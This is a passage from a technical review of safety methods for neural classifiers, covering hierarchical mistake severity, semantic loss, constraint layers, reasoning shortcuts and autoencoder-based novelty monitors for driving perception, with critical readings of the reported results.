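The hierarchy also has to reflect how the classes look. Bertinetto and colleagues repeated the experiments with the classes shuffled at random around the tree. Mistakes became much more severe, as measured on the shuffled tree, although top-1 accuracy was sometimes higher than with the real tree. A network can easily learn to confuse things that look alike, so grouping signs by danger may help less than using groups that also share a shape.

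### Mistake severity in newer work

More recent methods have largely escaped the trade. Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, give every node in the hierarchy its own axis in the space of the network's features. An image of a stop sign should have features along the axes for "stop" and "right-of-way sign" and none along the others, so related classes share part of their representation. They compared this with HAFrame, an earlier method that fixes the directions for related classes close together in the last layer. The soft-label figures come from earlier work:

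| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Severity | iNaturalist accuracy | Severity | Aircraft accuracy | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.8% | 2.33 | 70.9% | 2.23 | 79.6% | 2.09 |
| Soft labels, β = 4 | 67.9% | 2.21 | 22.7% | 2.06 | – | – |
| HAFrame | 77.5% | 2.24 | 71.1% | 2.05 | 80.6% | 2.00 |
| Hier-COS | 77.8% | 2.21 | 71.2% | 2.06 | 81.8% | 2.09 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on iNaturalist, Hier-COS matched strong soft labels on severity without losing accuracy. On photographs of aircraft, it improved accuracy but left severity unchanged, while HAFrame improved both. Most of these improvements in severity are below 10%.

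Two other studies compared methods that made about the same number of mistakes, which avoids the problem with the average. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compared a network that predicts every level of the biological classification with one that predicts only the species. Each network got the species wrong for 67 of 219 microscopic algae, but the first chose the right genus in 62 of those cases, compared with 45 for the second. *H²EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026) trains a small classifier at each branch of the tree and multiplies the results along the path to each class. When its network got the aircraft variant wrong, it had the right manufacturer 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for cross-entropy.

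Using a hierarchy may even raise accuracy. The loss in *When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) spreads part of the target from the correct class up to its ancestors and compares this target with the predicted probabilities summed over each branch. It gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, and the average gain over all 18 was 4.66 percentage points. But some of the baselines were weak. On a collection of bird photographs, one standard network scored 59.1% with cross-entropy and 67.9% with the new loss. A common technique that ignores the hierarchy, spreading a little of the target evenly over all classes, raised the cross-entropy score to 71.5%. Adding it to the new loss gave 73.2%.

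Chan and colleagues found that their loss matched or beat cross-entropy on 59 of 70 aircraft families, but they did not measure mistake severity. The network they used for this comparison was also about 11 points more accurate overall, so the result does not isolate the severity of its mistakes.

The most accurate model can still differ from the one with the mildest mistakes. *InformedXRD* (2026) found this when it ranked five classifiers of crystal symmetry on 325 mineral samples. However, the difference in severity between those two models was well within what chance could produce, so small test sets may not support such rankings.

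### Exclusions and degrees of similarity

Unlike distances between classes, logical rules can specify which combinations of labels are allowed. A HEX graph can encode that a picture may show both a dog and a sofa, that every husky is a dog, and that nothing is both a dog and a cat. Soft labels and hierarchical cross-entropy assume one correct class per image and use the softmax to exclude the others. They also need a label to measure distances from, whereas a semantic loss can use unlabelled images.

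Rules can't express that one wrong answer is better than another if both satisfy the rules. For a picture of a stop sign, "yield, and a right-of-way sign" and "speed limit, and not a right-of-way sign" both satisfy the hierarchy, so a network that is certain of either has zero semantic loss. If the parent class is added as a labelled output, the first answer gets two outputs wrong (stop and yield), while the second gets three wrong (stop, speed limit and right-of-way). The extra penalty for the second answer comes from the cross-entropy on the parent's label, not from the rule.

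*Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models* falls between the two approaches. It replaces the strict links of a HEX graph with uncertain ones, for cases such as an antelope, which is furry but less so than a grizzly bear. The 2015 paper reports that this outperformed the original model on several large image-classification tasks.

Tree distances are also limited for safety purposes because they are symmetric. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign has the same severity as the reverse, although the first can cause a collision and the second usually causes an unnecessary stop. The soft-label formula could use a table of asymmetric severities in place of d, but someone would have to decide how severe each confusion is, because a class hierarchy does not contain that information.

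## What training with constraints does not secure

Training with a semantic loss makes valid outputs more likely but does not guarantee them. Training balances the penalty against the ordinary loss, and the penalty is not applied when the network later makes predictions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, networks trained this way still broke the rules in about 30% of predicted grid paths and 45% of predicted sushi rankings.

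Reading each output separately can also turn a reasonable prediction into an invalid answer. Suppose the animal classifier gives 0.4 for dog, 0.35 for bear and 0.25 for human. All three round to 0, which breaks the exactly-one constraint, even though "dog" is the most probable valid answer.

### Layers that exclude invalid answers

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022), build the constraint into the network's last layer. For an input x, the probability of a complete answer y is

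p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x)

Here q(y | x) is the probability of y before the constraint applies, and c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. Z(x) is the sum of q over all satisfying assignments, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

With independent outputs of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, "no animal" is initially the most probable assignment, at 0.293. The three valid assignments have probabilities of 0.195, 0.158 and 0.098, which add up to 0.45. The layer gives "no animal" zero probability and divides the three valid probabilities by 0.45, so the answer is "dog" with probability 0.43.

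HEX graphs use the same division for class hierarchies. The newer layer accepts any propositional constraint that compiles into a circuit, and q doesn't have to treat the outputs as independent. For example, q can be a weighted average of several distributions that each treat the outputs as independent.

Training minimises −ln p for the correct answer. If q is independent, −ln Z is the semantic loss, so the training loss equals the cross-entropy minus the semantic loss. For a picture of a dog with outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that is 0.685 − 0.541 = 0.144. The semantic loss is subtracted rather than added because dividing by Z already removes the invalid answers, so training only has to make the correct answer more probable than the other valid ones.

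A second version of the layer puts learned weights on the "or" gates of the constraint's circuit, so no choice of weights can produce an invalid answer. The animal circuit first splits "dog" from "not dog", then splits "not dog" into "bear" and "human". If the network computes weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the first split and 0.6 and 0.4 for the second, "dog", "bear" and "human" get probabilities of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08.

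Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with semantic loss on the grid paths, sushi rankings and Warcraft maps, using new training runs. Subtracting the share of correct answers from the share of valid ones gives the last column:

| Task | Method | Whole answer right | Valid answer | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Labels only | 5.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Grid paths | Semantic loss | 28.5% | 75.2% | 46.7% |
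| Grid paths | Layer | 37.6% | 100% | 62.4% |
| Sushi rankings | Labels only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Sushi rankings | Semantic loss | 15.0% | 69.8% | 54.8% |
| Sushi rankings | Layer | 20.8% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Warcraft | Labels only | 55.0% | 56.9% | 1.9% |
| Warcraft | Semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% | 1.8% |
| Warcraft | Layer | 78.2% | 100% | 21.8% |

The layer gave the most correct answers on every task, but it also made mistakes harder to detect on the Warcraft task. Without the layer, nearly every valid route was the right one, so a simple validity check would have caught almost all the mistakes. With it, more than a fifth of the routes were wrong, and all of them passed that check. These mistakes may do little harm here, since Ahmed and colleagues report that the layer's wrong routes cost nearly as little as the best ones.

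They also tested the layer on 12 datasets with class hierarchies, comparing it with Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's network, which already guarantees consistent labels. The layer got the complete set of labels right more often on 11 of them. It did so for 58.7% of microalgae images, compared with 48.2% for the other network, but for less than 8% of examples in each of the eight gene datasets.

Semantic loss and the layer both need a compiled constraint, but only the layer adds computation after training, because it evaluates its circuits for every prediction. If q and the constraint have separate circuits, the time can grow with the product of their sizes. Computing the probabilities for one batch of Warcraft maps took 14 seconds. Finding the most probable answer can also require an approximation.

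PiShield, a software package from 2024, is another way to get the guarantee. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes PiShield's "shield layers" as guaranteeing that outputs satisfy the constraints whatever the input. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's layer is a simple example of the same idea, since it raises the output for "animal" to at least that for "dog".

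### When the constraint itself is wrong

If a constraint mistakenly excludes a correct answer, a layer that enforces the constraint prevents the network from ever giving that answer. A semantic loss with the same mistake only makes the answer less likely, because the labels can still outweigh the penalty.

This matters more if engineers stop writing constraints by hand. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write constraints from plain-English descriptions of 18 tasks. They trained a semantic probabilistic layer with each generated constraint and compared its F1 score with that of a layer that used the expert's constraint. The F1 score combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found.

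OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025), the largest of the three models in this test, wrote a usable constraint for every task, and 16 of the 18 were logically equivalent to the expert's. One of the smaller models failed on six tasks and the other on seven. When a model wrote a usable constraint, the F1 score differed on average by less than 0.03 from the score with the expert's version.

One of the tasks was ROAD-R, a collection of driving scenes whose labels must satisfy a list of logical requirements. With the expert's constraint, the layer's predictions met every requirement but had an F1 score of only 0.31. With the constraint from gpt-oss-120b, which allowed some invalid label combinations and excluded some valid ones, the F1 score fell to 0.22. The faulty constraint may not explain that drop, because the score fell by as much on a visual logic task where the two constraints were equivalent.

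Constraints that were too loose did little harm. For Warcraft, gpt-oss-120b's constraint allowed 1.75 times as many routes as the expert's, and the F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.84. A network can learn from the labelled examples to avoid the extra routes, at least on maps like those in training. On another visual logic task, the smallest model's constraint was too strict. It kept only 2% of the valid answers, and the score dropped from 0.81 to 0.70.

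### Measuring compliance apart from accuracy

Accuracy scores all wrong answers the same, whether or not they break a rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) illustrates this with a family database that lists Alice as Daniel's sister. Two models are asked who Alice is married to. The correct answer is Emmanuel, but one model answers "Christopher" and the other "Daniel". Both are wrong, but only "Daniel" breaks the rule that siblings can't be married.

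The Rule Violation Score can be calculated without the correct answers. It adds each prediction separately to the known facts and checks for contradictions. For a hard rule, which allows no exceptions, the score is the number of contradictions. For a soft rule, it is the rate of contradictions among the predictions divided by the rate in the data. If the data contradict a rule in 1% of the cases that can test it and the predictions do so in 3%, the score is 3.

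On a dataset of family relations, the neural network CompGCN ranked the right answers higher than UniKER, which combines a network with rules. CompGCN's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first, was 0.912, compared with 0.874 for UniKER. However, CompGCN contradicted each hard rule an average of 426 times, compared with 62.5 times for UniKER.

The average hides large differences between rules. For the rule that a brother of someone's sister is also that person's brother, CompGCN's predictions led to 1,160 contradictions in 4,626 testable cases, and UniKER's led to 35 in 3,158. CompGCN did better on a rule about aunts, with 6 contradictions in 662 cases against UniKER's 27 in 1,013. These rates are a fairer comparison than the hard-rule score, which is a count and so also grows with the number of testable cases.

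The score can also expose a bad rule. Delplanque and colleagues deliberately included a rule that makes every parent of a son a father. The data contradicted it in 46.7% of the testable cases, since many of those parents are mothers.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy a constraint while its outputs stand for the wrong concepts, which is called a reasoning shortcut. A perfect compliance score therefore doesn't show that each output represents the concept it is named after.

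Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, give a minimal example. A network sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The training label gives only whether they differ, so two readings fit every label:

| Digits shown | Label | Correct reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | same | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0 and 1 | different | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
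| 1 and 0 | different | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | same | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both readings have zero semantic loss on all four pairs. All 20 networks the researchers trained this way learned to predict the label almost perfectly, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

The swap does no harm until something else uses the digits. A driving network, for example, might have outputs for "pedestrian" and "red light" but learn only from whether the driver stopped, with the rule that either one requires a stop. It could exchange the two outputs and still predict every stop. A second program that used the pedestrian output to decide when to sound the horn would then sound it at red lights.

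### The missing six

Networks can also satisfy an implication by making its "if" part false, as some did with the fuzzy rules about cats and frogs. Takemura and Inoue (2026) designed an MNIST test for this in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. They removed the labels from every 6 and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network that already recognises 9s should be able to learn 6s from this rule.

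The network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule every time because it never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9. It also recognised none of the 6s. Its accuracy over all ten digits was 76.1%, compared with 88.4% for a network trained without the rule. The 100% satisfaction was a sign of failure, because a network that had learned both digits would classify most upside-down 6s as 9s. When the researchers hid the 9s instead and reversed the rule, the network trained with semantic loss recognised none of the 9s.

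The gradient shows why this happens. Let a be the output for "9" on the upside-down image and b the output for "6" on the original. The rule fails with probability a(1 − b), so the semantic loss is −ln(1 − a(1 − b)). Training can lower this loss by reducing a or raising b, and it does so by adjusting the raw scores. The slope of an output p with respect to its raw score is p(1 − p), so by the chain rule, the push to lower the score for "9" is (1 − a)/b times as strong as the push to raise the score for "6".

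Suppose a is 0.67, and b is 0.01 because the network has never been given the label "6". The ratio is then 0.33/0.01 = 33. As training lowers a, the ratio increases, and the network unlearns the upside-down 9 long before it learns the 6.

Two other methods did much better. DeepStochLog, which combines a network with a probabilistic grammar, recognised 97.7% of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's own method, which represents the rules as a matrix, recognised 92.3%. On USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, those figures fell to 56.6% and 42.4%.

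Takemura and Inoue argue that their method works because each output corresponds to exactly one logical statement, whereas fuzzy methods can satisfy a rule with partial truth values. This doesn't fully explain the results, because NeurASP, a system that also keeps a separate statement for each output, recognised none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that how a system trains must matter too. They also count semantic loss among the fuzzy methods, although it computes an exact probability.

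### Checking whether the rules fix the meaning

Engineers can look for some shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat the meaning of each output as an unknown and use a logic solver to find every set of meanings that satisfies the rules. If the solver finds only the intended set, the rules allow no shortcut.

In one example, a network must tell apart images of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The values it assigns to images of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must those it assigns to images of 1 and 2. Even if each value can be used only once, eight assignments satisfy both rules. One is correct, another swaps 1 and 2, and another swaps 0 and 3. Fixing the correct value for images of 1 leaves two possible assignments, and fixing it for images of 0 as well leaves only the correct one.

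A quicker test for shortcuts is to exchange two values in a valid reading and check whether the result is also valid. If it is, there is a shortcut, but a shortcut can exist even when no such exchange works. Suppose there are three kinds of image, and each must have a value one higher than the last, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Exchanging any two values breaks this rule, but moving all three up by one doesn't, so three readings are valid.

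The full check can be very slow, because deciding whether a shortcut exists is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. On eight benchmark tasks, though, the solver took about half a second or less when limited to listing 10,000 shortcuts. It found one shortcut in the task with pairs of 0s and 1s and reached the limit on both driving tasks. The researchers used only a few artificial examples for the driving tasks, so the full training data might rule out many of those shortcuts.

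Even when the rules allow only one reading, training may not find it. Takemura and Inoue tested this with the digits 0 to 4, using the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums determine the readings of 0 and 1, but a network can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 determines the reading of 2, and the other sums then determine those of 3 and 4.

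After that addition, NeurASP's accuracy on single digits rose from 41.1% to 97.4%. With semantic loss, accuracy stayed at 19.1% and was only 27.1% after two more sums. A shortcut can't explain the semantic loss results, because the rules no longer allowed one. The network had failed to learn from the rules in the five passes through the data that every method got.

### The debate on independence

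Semantic loss treats a network's outputs as independent, which limits the kinds of uncertainty the network can express. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) use the example of a traffic light whose red and green lights can't both be on. If the network gives probability r that red is on and g that green is on, the probability of breaking the rule is r × g, and the semantic loss is −ln(1 − rg). This is zero only if r or g is zero, so to reach zero loss the network must be certain that one particular light is off, even if the picture gives no evidence for that.

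If the evidence supports "only red" and "only green" equally, the right prediction gives each a probability of 0.5. No pair of independent outputs can do this. Setting both outputs to 0.5 gives "both on" a probability of 0.25, and setting either output to zero excludes one of the two possibilities.

The researchers prove that, for every constraint, independent outputs have zero semantic loss only if the outputs that equal exactly 0 or 1 are enough on their own to make the constraint true. They also show that zero-loss solutions can be disconnected from one another. For example, a network that must read two digits that add up to 5 can't move gradually from "2 and 3" to "1 and 4" without giving some probability to pairs with the wrong sum. Training can therefore get stuck at the wrong pair.

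The push towards certainty can also help. It made semantic loss useful on unlabelled MNIST images because each image shows a single digit.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, tested the traffic light example. They represented each light with an MNIST image, using a 1 for "on" and a 0 for "off", and labelled each pair only as obeying or breaking the rule. Networks with independent outputs learned to classify both lights almost perfectly. When trained without the pairs that broke the rule, the networks predicted "both off" for every input. The researchers concluded that the bias towards certainty comes from leaving out these negative examples, not from independence.

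They also tried a network with a single softmax over all four combinations, which doesn't assume independence. For pairs that obeyed the rule, it gave most of the probability to the same combination whatever the picture showed. The loss for these pairs depends only on the total probability of the three permitted combinations, so whichever one starts with slightly more probability tends to end up with most of it.

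Faronius and Dos Martires describe negative examples as part of the original semantic loss. But in Xu and colleagues' definition, every correct answer satisfies the constraint, so there are no negative examples. The experiment therefore addresses a different question from the 2024 theorems. If a pair is labelled as breaking the rule, both lights must be on, so the label fully identifies both images. Once the network can recognise a 1, it learns to recognise a 0 from the remaining pairs.

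Van Krieken and colleagues made this point in their 2025 reply and returned to the task with the labels "same" and "different", neither of which reveals a pair's digits. For a "different" pair, a prediction that reflects this uncertainty gives "0, 1" and "1, 0" a probability of 0.5 each. Independent outputs of 0.5 would instead give all four possible pairs a probability of 0.25, so the network could no longer predict the label. They prove that independent outputs can express uncertainty between several readings only in rare cases, such as when the readings differ in an output that the rule ignores.

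They then compared independent outputs with two richer kinds. A "joint" network has one softmax over all four combinations, and a "sequential" network predicts the first digit and then the second given the first. One of the two losses rewards any probability on permitted combinations, and for independent outputs it is the semantic loss. The other, which Mendez-Lucero and colleagues also used, rewards spreading the probability evenly over the permitted combinations. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

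| Outputs | Loss rewards | Traffic light: digits right | Calibration error | Same or different: digits right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Any valid answer | 99.9% | 0.2 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Joint | Any valid answer | 69.3% | 29.7 | 53.6% | 45.0 |
| Joint | Even spread | 75.7% | 0.8 | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| Sequential | Any valid answer | 99.9% | 0.1 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Sequential | Even spread | 88.8% | 15.0 | 51.0% | 10.2 |

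The 2024 theorems show that independent outputs can't express certain kinds of doubt, and the reply doesn't refute them. The reply shows that this limitation does no harm when the data determine what each output means. It also shows that independence isn't the only cause of overconfidence. The table supports this, since richer outputs stayed overconfident on the "same or different" task until the loss was changed too.

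Treating outputs as independent also causes problems when the input is ambiguous. If a van hides part of the road, for example, a driving network might be able to tell only that one of two things is behind it. Independent outputs couldn't represent that, even with perfect training data.

### Remedies and their costs

Richer output distributions can represent uncertainty between different readings of an input, but they need a suitable network and loss. No combination in the table did best on both tasks. The even-spread loss reduced overconfidence when the digits were ambiguous, but it lowered the sequential network's accuracy on the traffic light from 99.9% to 88.8%. Richer distributions also take more computation, although circuits such as those in semantic probabilistic layers can keep the calculation exact.

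Another option is to train several networks with independent outputs and average their predictions. BEARS, a method that Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with networks that learn different readings. Suppose one network gives probability 1 to reading a pair as "0, 1" and another gives probability 1 to "1, 0". Their average gives each of these readings probability 0.5 and gives no probability to "0, 0" or "1, 1". This approach requires training and running several networks, and it works only if they learn different readings.

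Both approaches reveal the uncertainty but do not resolve it. On the "same or different" task, every method in the table classified about half the digits correctly, because the data fit the correct labelling and the swapped one equally well.

Labelling the concepts themselves can remove shortcuts, and van Krieken and colleagues call it the most reliable remedy, though a costly one. Takemura and colleagues counted how many outputs need a fixed meaning before no shortcut remains. One was enough for the pairs of 0s and 1s, and one of five was enough for the sums with the digits 0 to 4. For BDD-OIA, one of the two driving tasks, their method had to fix all 21 outputs, so the rules did not reduce the labelling needed. On the other driving task, some shortcuts remained after 100 rounds.

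## Replacing pixel error in an autoencoder monitor

Labels fix the meaning of a network's outputs only for the classes that people have labeled. A traffic-sign classifier on the road will eventually encounter a type of sign that was missing from its training data, and it will assign that sign to one of the classes it was trained on. Rausch and colleagues built their monitor to detect such inputs while the classifier is running.

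### The dependability cage

The monitor belongs to a safety architecture called the dependability cage, which Aniculaesei and colleagues introduced in 2018. Engineers can test ordinary software against a written specification, but for a perception network they have only a collection of labelled examples, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. The cage therefore uses two monitors to keep checking the system after its release.

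The qualitative monitor calculates which actions would be safe in the current situation and raises an alarm if the car's planned action isn't one of them. That calculation assumes the situation falls within the system's specification. The quantitative monitor tests this assumption by comparing the current sensor data with the data the developers used for training and testing. When either monitor raises an alarm, another component moves the car into a safer state, for instance by switching off some automated functions. The cage also records the sensor data for engineers to use in retraining.

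An autoencoder with a threshold on pixel error is one possible quantitative monitor for camera images. Rausch and colleagues object that two images can look alike and still require different responses. Their example is two street scenes with pedestrians near a zebra crossing, where the car must stop in one but can drive on in the other.

### Withholding three digits

Rausch and colleagues' baseline was a monitor that Richter and Roy described in 2017. Its autoencoder has layers of 784, 50, 50, 50 and 784 neurons and learns to reconstruct MNIST digits. After training, the engineer calculates the reconstruction MSE of every training image and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of these errors. Rausch and colleagues reproduced this monitor and tested it on 100 digits and on 100 letters from notMNIST, a collection of letters in unusual typefaces. It accepted every digit and flagged every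 letter.

They suspected that this worked only because the letters look so different from handwriting. To test this, they withheld the digits 2, 3 and 5 and trained the autoencoder on 30,000 images of the other seven. The new test had 100 images of known digits, 100 of withheld digits and 100 of letters. They also trained a classifier on the seven known digits and tried it alone as a monitor that flagged any image for which no class had a probability above 0.99.

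The table gives the number of images flagged in each group of 100, for these two monitors and for three that the researchers developed from them:

| Monitor | Known digits | Withheld digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 3 | 86 | 31 |
| Pixel error, original autoencoder | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Pixel error, middle layer of 7 neurons | 2 | 42 | 100 |
| Pixel error, all three sizing rules | 8 | 92 | 100 |
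| Semantic error | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The classifier gives low confidence to most of the withheld digits, but it assigns 69 of the letters to digit classes with high confidence. The original autoencoder, in contrast, reconstructs letters badly but reconstructs 83 of the withheld digits well enough that their error stays below the threshold.

### Sizing the autoencoder

An autoencoder with 50 neurons in the middle can describe many shapes that it never trained on, including a 3. Rausch and colleagues therefore wanted the middle layer to have room for the known classes and little else. They propose three rules, where n is the number of known classes and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

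- The middle layer has between ⌈log₂ n⌉ and n neurons. For seven classes, that is between 3 and 7. Three is the number of binary digits needed to give each class its own code, and seven allows one neuron per class.
- The whole network has between 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 and 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 layers, including input and output. The number must be odd, so seven classes require 7 or 9 layers.
- The layers shrink exponentially towards the middle and then grow again. In a seven-layer network for MNIST, the outer hidden layers have 512 to 1,024 neurons and the next ones 128 to 512.

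Reducing the middle layer to 7 neurons, with no other change, raised the number of withheld digits flagged from 17 to 42. (The paper's counts for that group add up to only 99.) The researchers then tried networks that followed all three rules. The best had layers of 784, 512, 128, 7, 128, 512 and 784 neurons, and it flagged 92.

The paper gives an intuition for these rules but no derivation, and its authors acknowledge that they have not tested the rules extensively. The size of the middle layer depends on the number of classes, regardless of how much the images within a class vary. Photographs of seven kinds of vehicle would also get at most seven neurons, although they differ in viewpoint, lighting and background. The paper describes only one set of withheld digits, so the winning network may have scored best partly because it happened to suit those 100 images.

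False alarms also rose. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, about 1 known digit in 100 should exceed it, but 8 did, more than chance would explain. The larger network probably reconstructs its training images more accurately than new images of the same digits, which makes a threshold taken from the training images too strict.

### Comparing classes instead of pixels

The last monitor in the table keeps the 512-128-7-128-512 autoencoder and replaces the threshold on MSE with the semantic error:

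1. The classifier assigns the input to a class, which requires a probability of at least 0.99.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds the input.
3. The same classifier assigns the rebuilt image to a class in the same way.
4. The monitor accepts the input if the two classes match and flags it if they differ.

The autoencoder still trained on MSE alone, without information from the classifier. Only the decision rule is new, and it had a precedent in MagNet, a 2017 defence against deliberately altered images that also compared a classifier's outputs before and after reconstruction.

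Suppose the input is a 3. The classifier has no class for 3s and labels it, say, an 8. The autoencoder has learned to draw only the seven known digits. The monitor flags the input if the autoencoder's copy looks like a 9, because the classes differ, but accepts it if the copy looks like an 8. The semantic error therefore detects a new class only indirectly, when the classifier and the autoencoder mistake the input for different known classes.

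The same limit applies to the example of the 3 and the 8, which differ by ten pixels. Suppose the autoencoder rebuilds an unfamiliar 8 as a 3. The classifier has no class for 8, so the semantic error detects the substitution only if the classifier labels the original as something other than 3.

The paper doesn't specify what the monitor does when neither the image nor its copy reaches a probability of 0.99. This matters because the classifier alone left 86 of the withheld digits without a class. If the monitor flags those images regardless of the copy, the confidence threshold accounts for most of the perfect score, and comparing classes accounts for at most 14 images.

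The comparison accounts for most of the false alarms. The classifier found a class for 97 of the 100 known digits, so at least 17 of the 20 false alarms arose because it gave the copy a different class or none. A digit compressed into seven neurons loses detail, and a copy that the classifier would call a 4 with a probability of 0.95 counts as a mismatch.

### What 100 images can establish

The monitor missed none of the 100 withheld digits, but by the usual 95% standard its true miss rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, it would still get through 100 digits without a miss about one time in 20, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, as 20 in 100 fits a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

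In the preprint, the monitor misses 83% of withheld digits with the original autoencoder, 8% with the sizing rules and 0% with the semantic error. The journal version, also from 2021, gives 84%, 4% and 0%. In both versions, nearly all the improvement comes from resizing the autoencoder while the monitor still uses pixel error.

The final step depends on eight images in the preprint and four in the journal version. If two monitors were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same monitor one time in eight, and eight disagreements would do so one time in 128. The journal figures alone are therefore weak evidence that the semantic error catches more. Yunsu Cho, who later joined the group, reproduced the experiments from a draft of the paper, which helps to rule out mistakes in the code but doesn't test other kinds of image.

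A bigger difficulty is that the semantic error also raised 20 false alarms, compared with 8 for pixel error with the same autoencoder. Lowering the pixel-error threshold until it also produced 20 false alarms might have caught some or all of the eight missed digits, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether comparing classes separates known from novel digits better than comparing pixels does, or only has the same effect as a stricter threshold.

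A simpler way to combine the two networks is to flag an image if either the classifier's confidence is too low or the pixel error is too high. The counts in the table show that this rule would have flagged every letter and at least 92 of the 100 withheld digits, possibly all of them. It would have raised between 8 and 11 false alarms, about half as many as the semantic error did.

### False alarms when novel inputs are rare

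Half the digits in the test were novel, but in use most inputs should be familiar. Suppose that a monitor sees 10,000 digits, of which 1% belong to withheld classes, and that the rates from the experiment hold:

| Monitor | Novel digits caught | Novel digits missed | False alarms | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 86 | 14 | 297 | 1 in 4.5 |
| Pixel error, all three sizing rules | 92 | 8 | 792 | 1 in 9.6 |
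| Semantic error | 100 | 0 | 1,980 | 1 in 21 |

If only one digit in 1,000 were novel, about 1 alarm in 200 from the semantic error would be genuine.

Rausch and colleagues reasonably reply that false alarms are less critical for safety than misses, but this doesn't establish how many false alarms are acceptable. In the table, replacing pixel error with the semantic error catches 8 more novel digits and adds 1,188 false alarms, or about 150 for each extra digit. At this proportion of novel digits, the change reduces total harm if a miss is more than about 150 times as harmful as a false alarm.

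The answer depends on what an alarm triggers. If the cage only records the image for later retraining, a false alarm uses some storage and perhaps takes a few seconds of a labeller's time, so a ratio of 150 is easy to justify, but if the alarm makes a car brake on a motorway, false alarms are themselves a hazard.

The monitor uses the same classifier for both images, so the classifier's faults also affect the monitor. If the classifier confidently classifies a badly written 7 as a 1, it will probably classify a faithful copy as a 1 too, so the classes match and the monitor misses the mistake. A second classifier, trained separately, might classify the copy differently.

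### Road images

Rausch and colleagues say that digits and letters differ from what a car's cameras record and that their results can't be generalised. They call for tests on real traffic images. That is a large step because a street scene contains many objects, so a monitor would have to compare two lists of objects. The 2021 paper doesn't define when two lists count as the same.

The Clausthal group did apply another method to road images. In *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) used Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of driving scenes with varied weather, lighting and numbers of objects. They point out that most earlier work on anomaly detection used small images with a single object in each. They studied GANomaly, a detector that compares the compressed code of an image with that of its reconstruction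 and uses no classifier.

A later paper from the group, *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024), renames the quantitative monitor the "situation monitor" and still refers readers to the 2021 work for its design. The 2024 experiments concern the cage's other monitor and used a stationary model car, a wooden dummy and a toy traffic light. Aslam and colleagues leave joining the two monitors to future work. Neither paper tests the semantic error on road images, so the evidence for it is still the experiment with digits and letters.

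### Safety gain and availability cost

Counts of misses and false alarms leave out what the rest of the system does with an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include it. Let S be a score for how safe the events after a prediction are, and M a score for how well the system carries out its task. Averaged over all inputs:

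- safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
- availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

For a simple classifier, S can be 0 when the classifier is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. M can be 0 when the classifier is right and the monitor raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is the share of all inputs that are errors the monitor catches, residual hazard is the share that are errors it misses, and availability cost is the share that are correct answers it rejects. In the example with 1% novel digits, if the novel digits are treated as the errors, the monitor that uses semantic error has a safety gain of 0.01, no residual hazard and an availability cost of 0.198.

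These simple scores treat every mistake alike, but Guerin and colleagues note that S can also give more weight to the more dangerous confusions.

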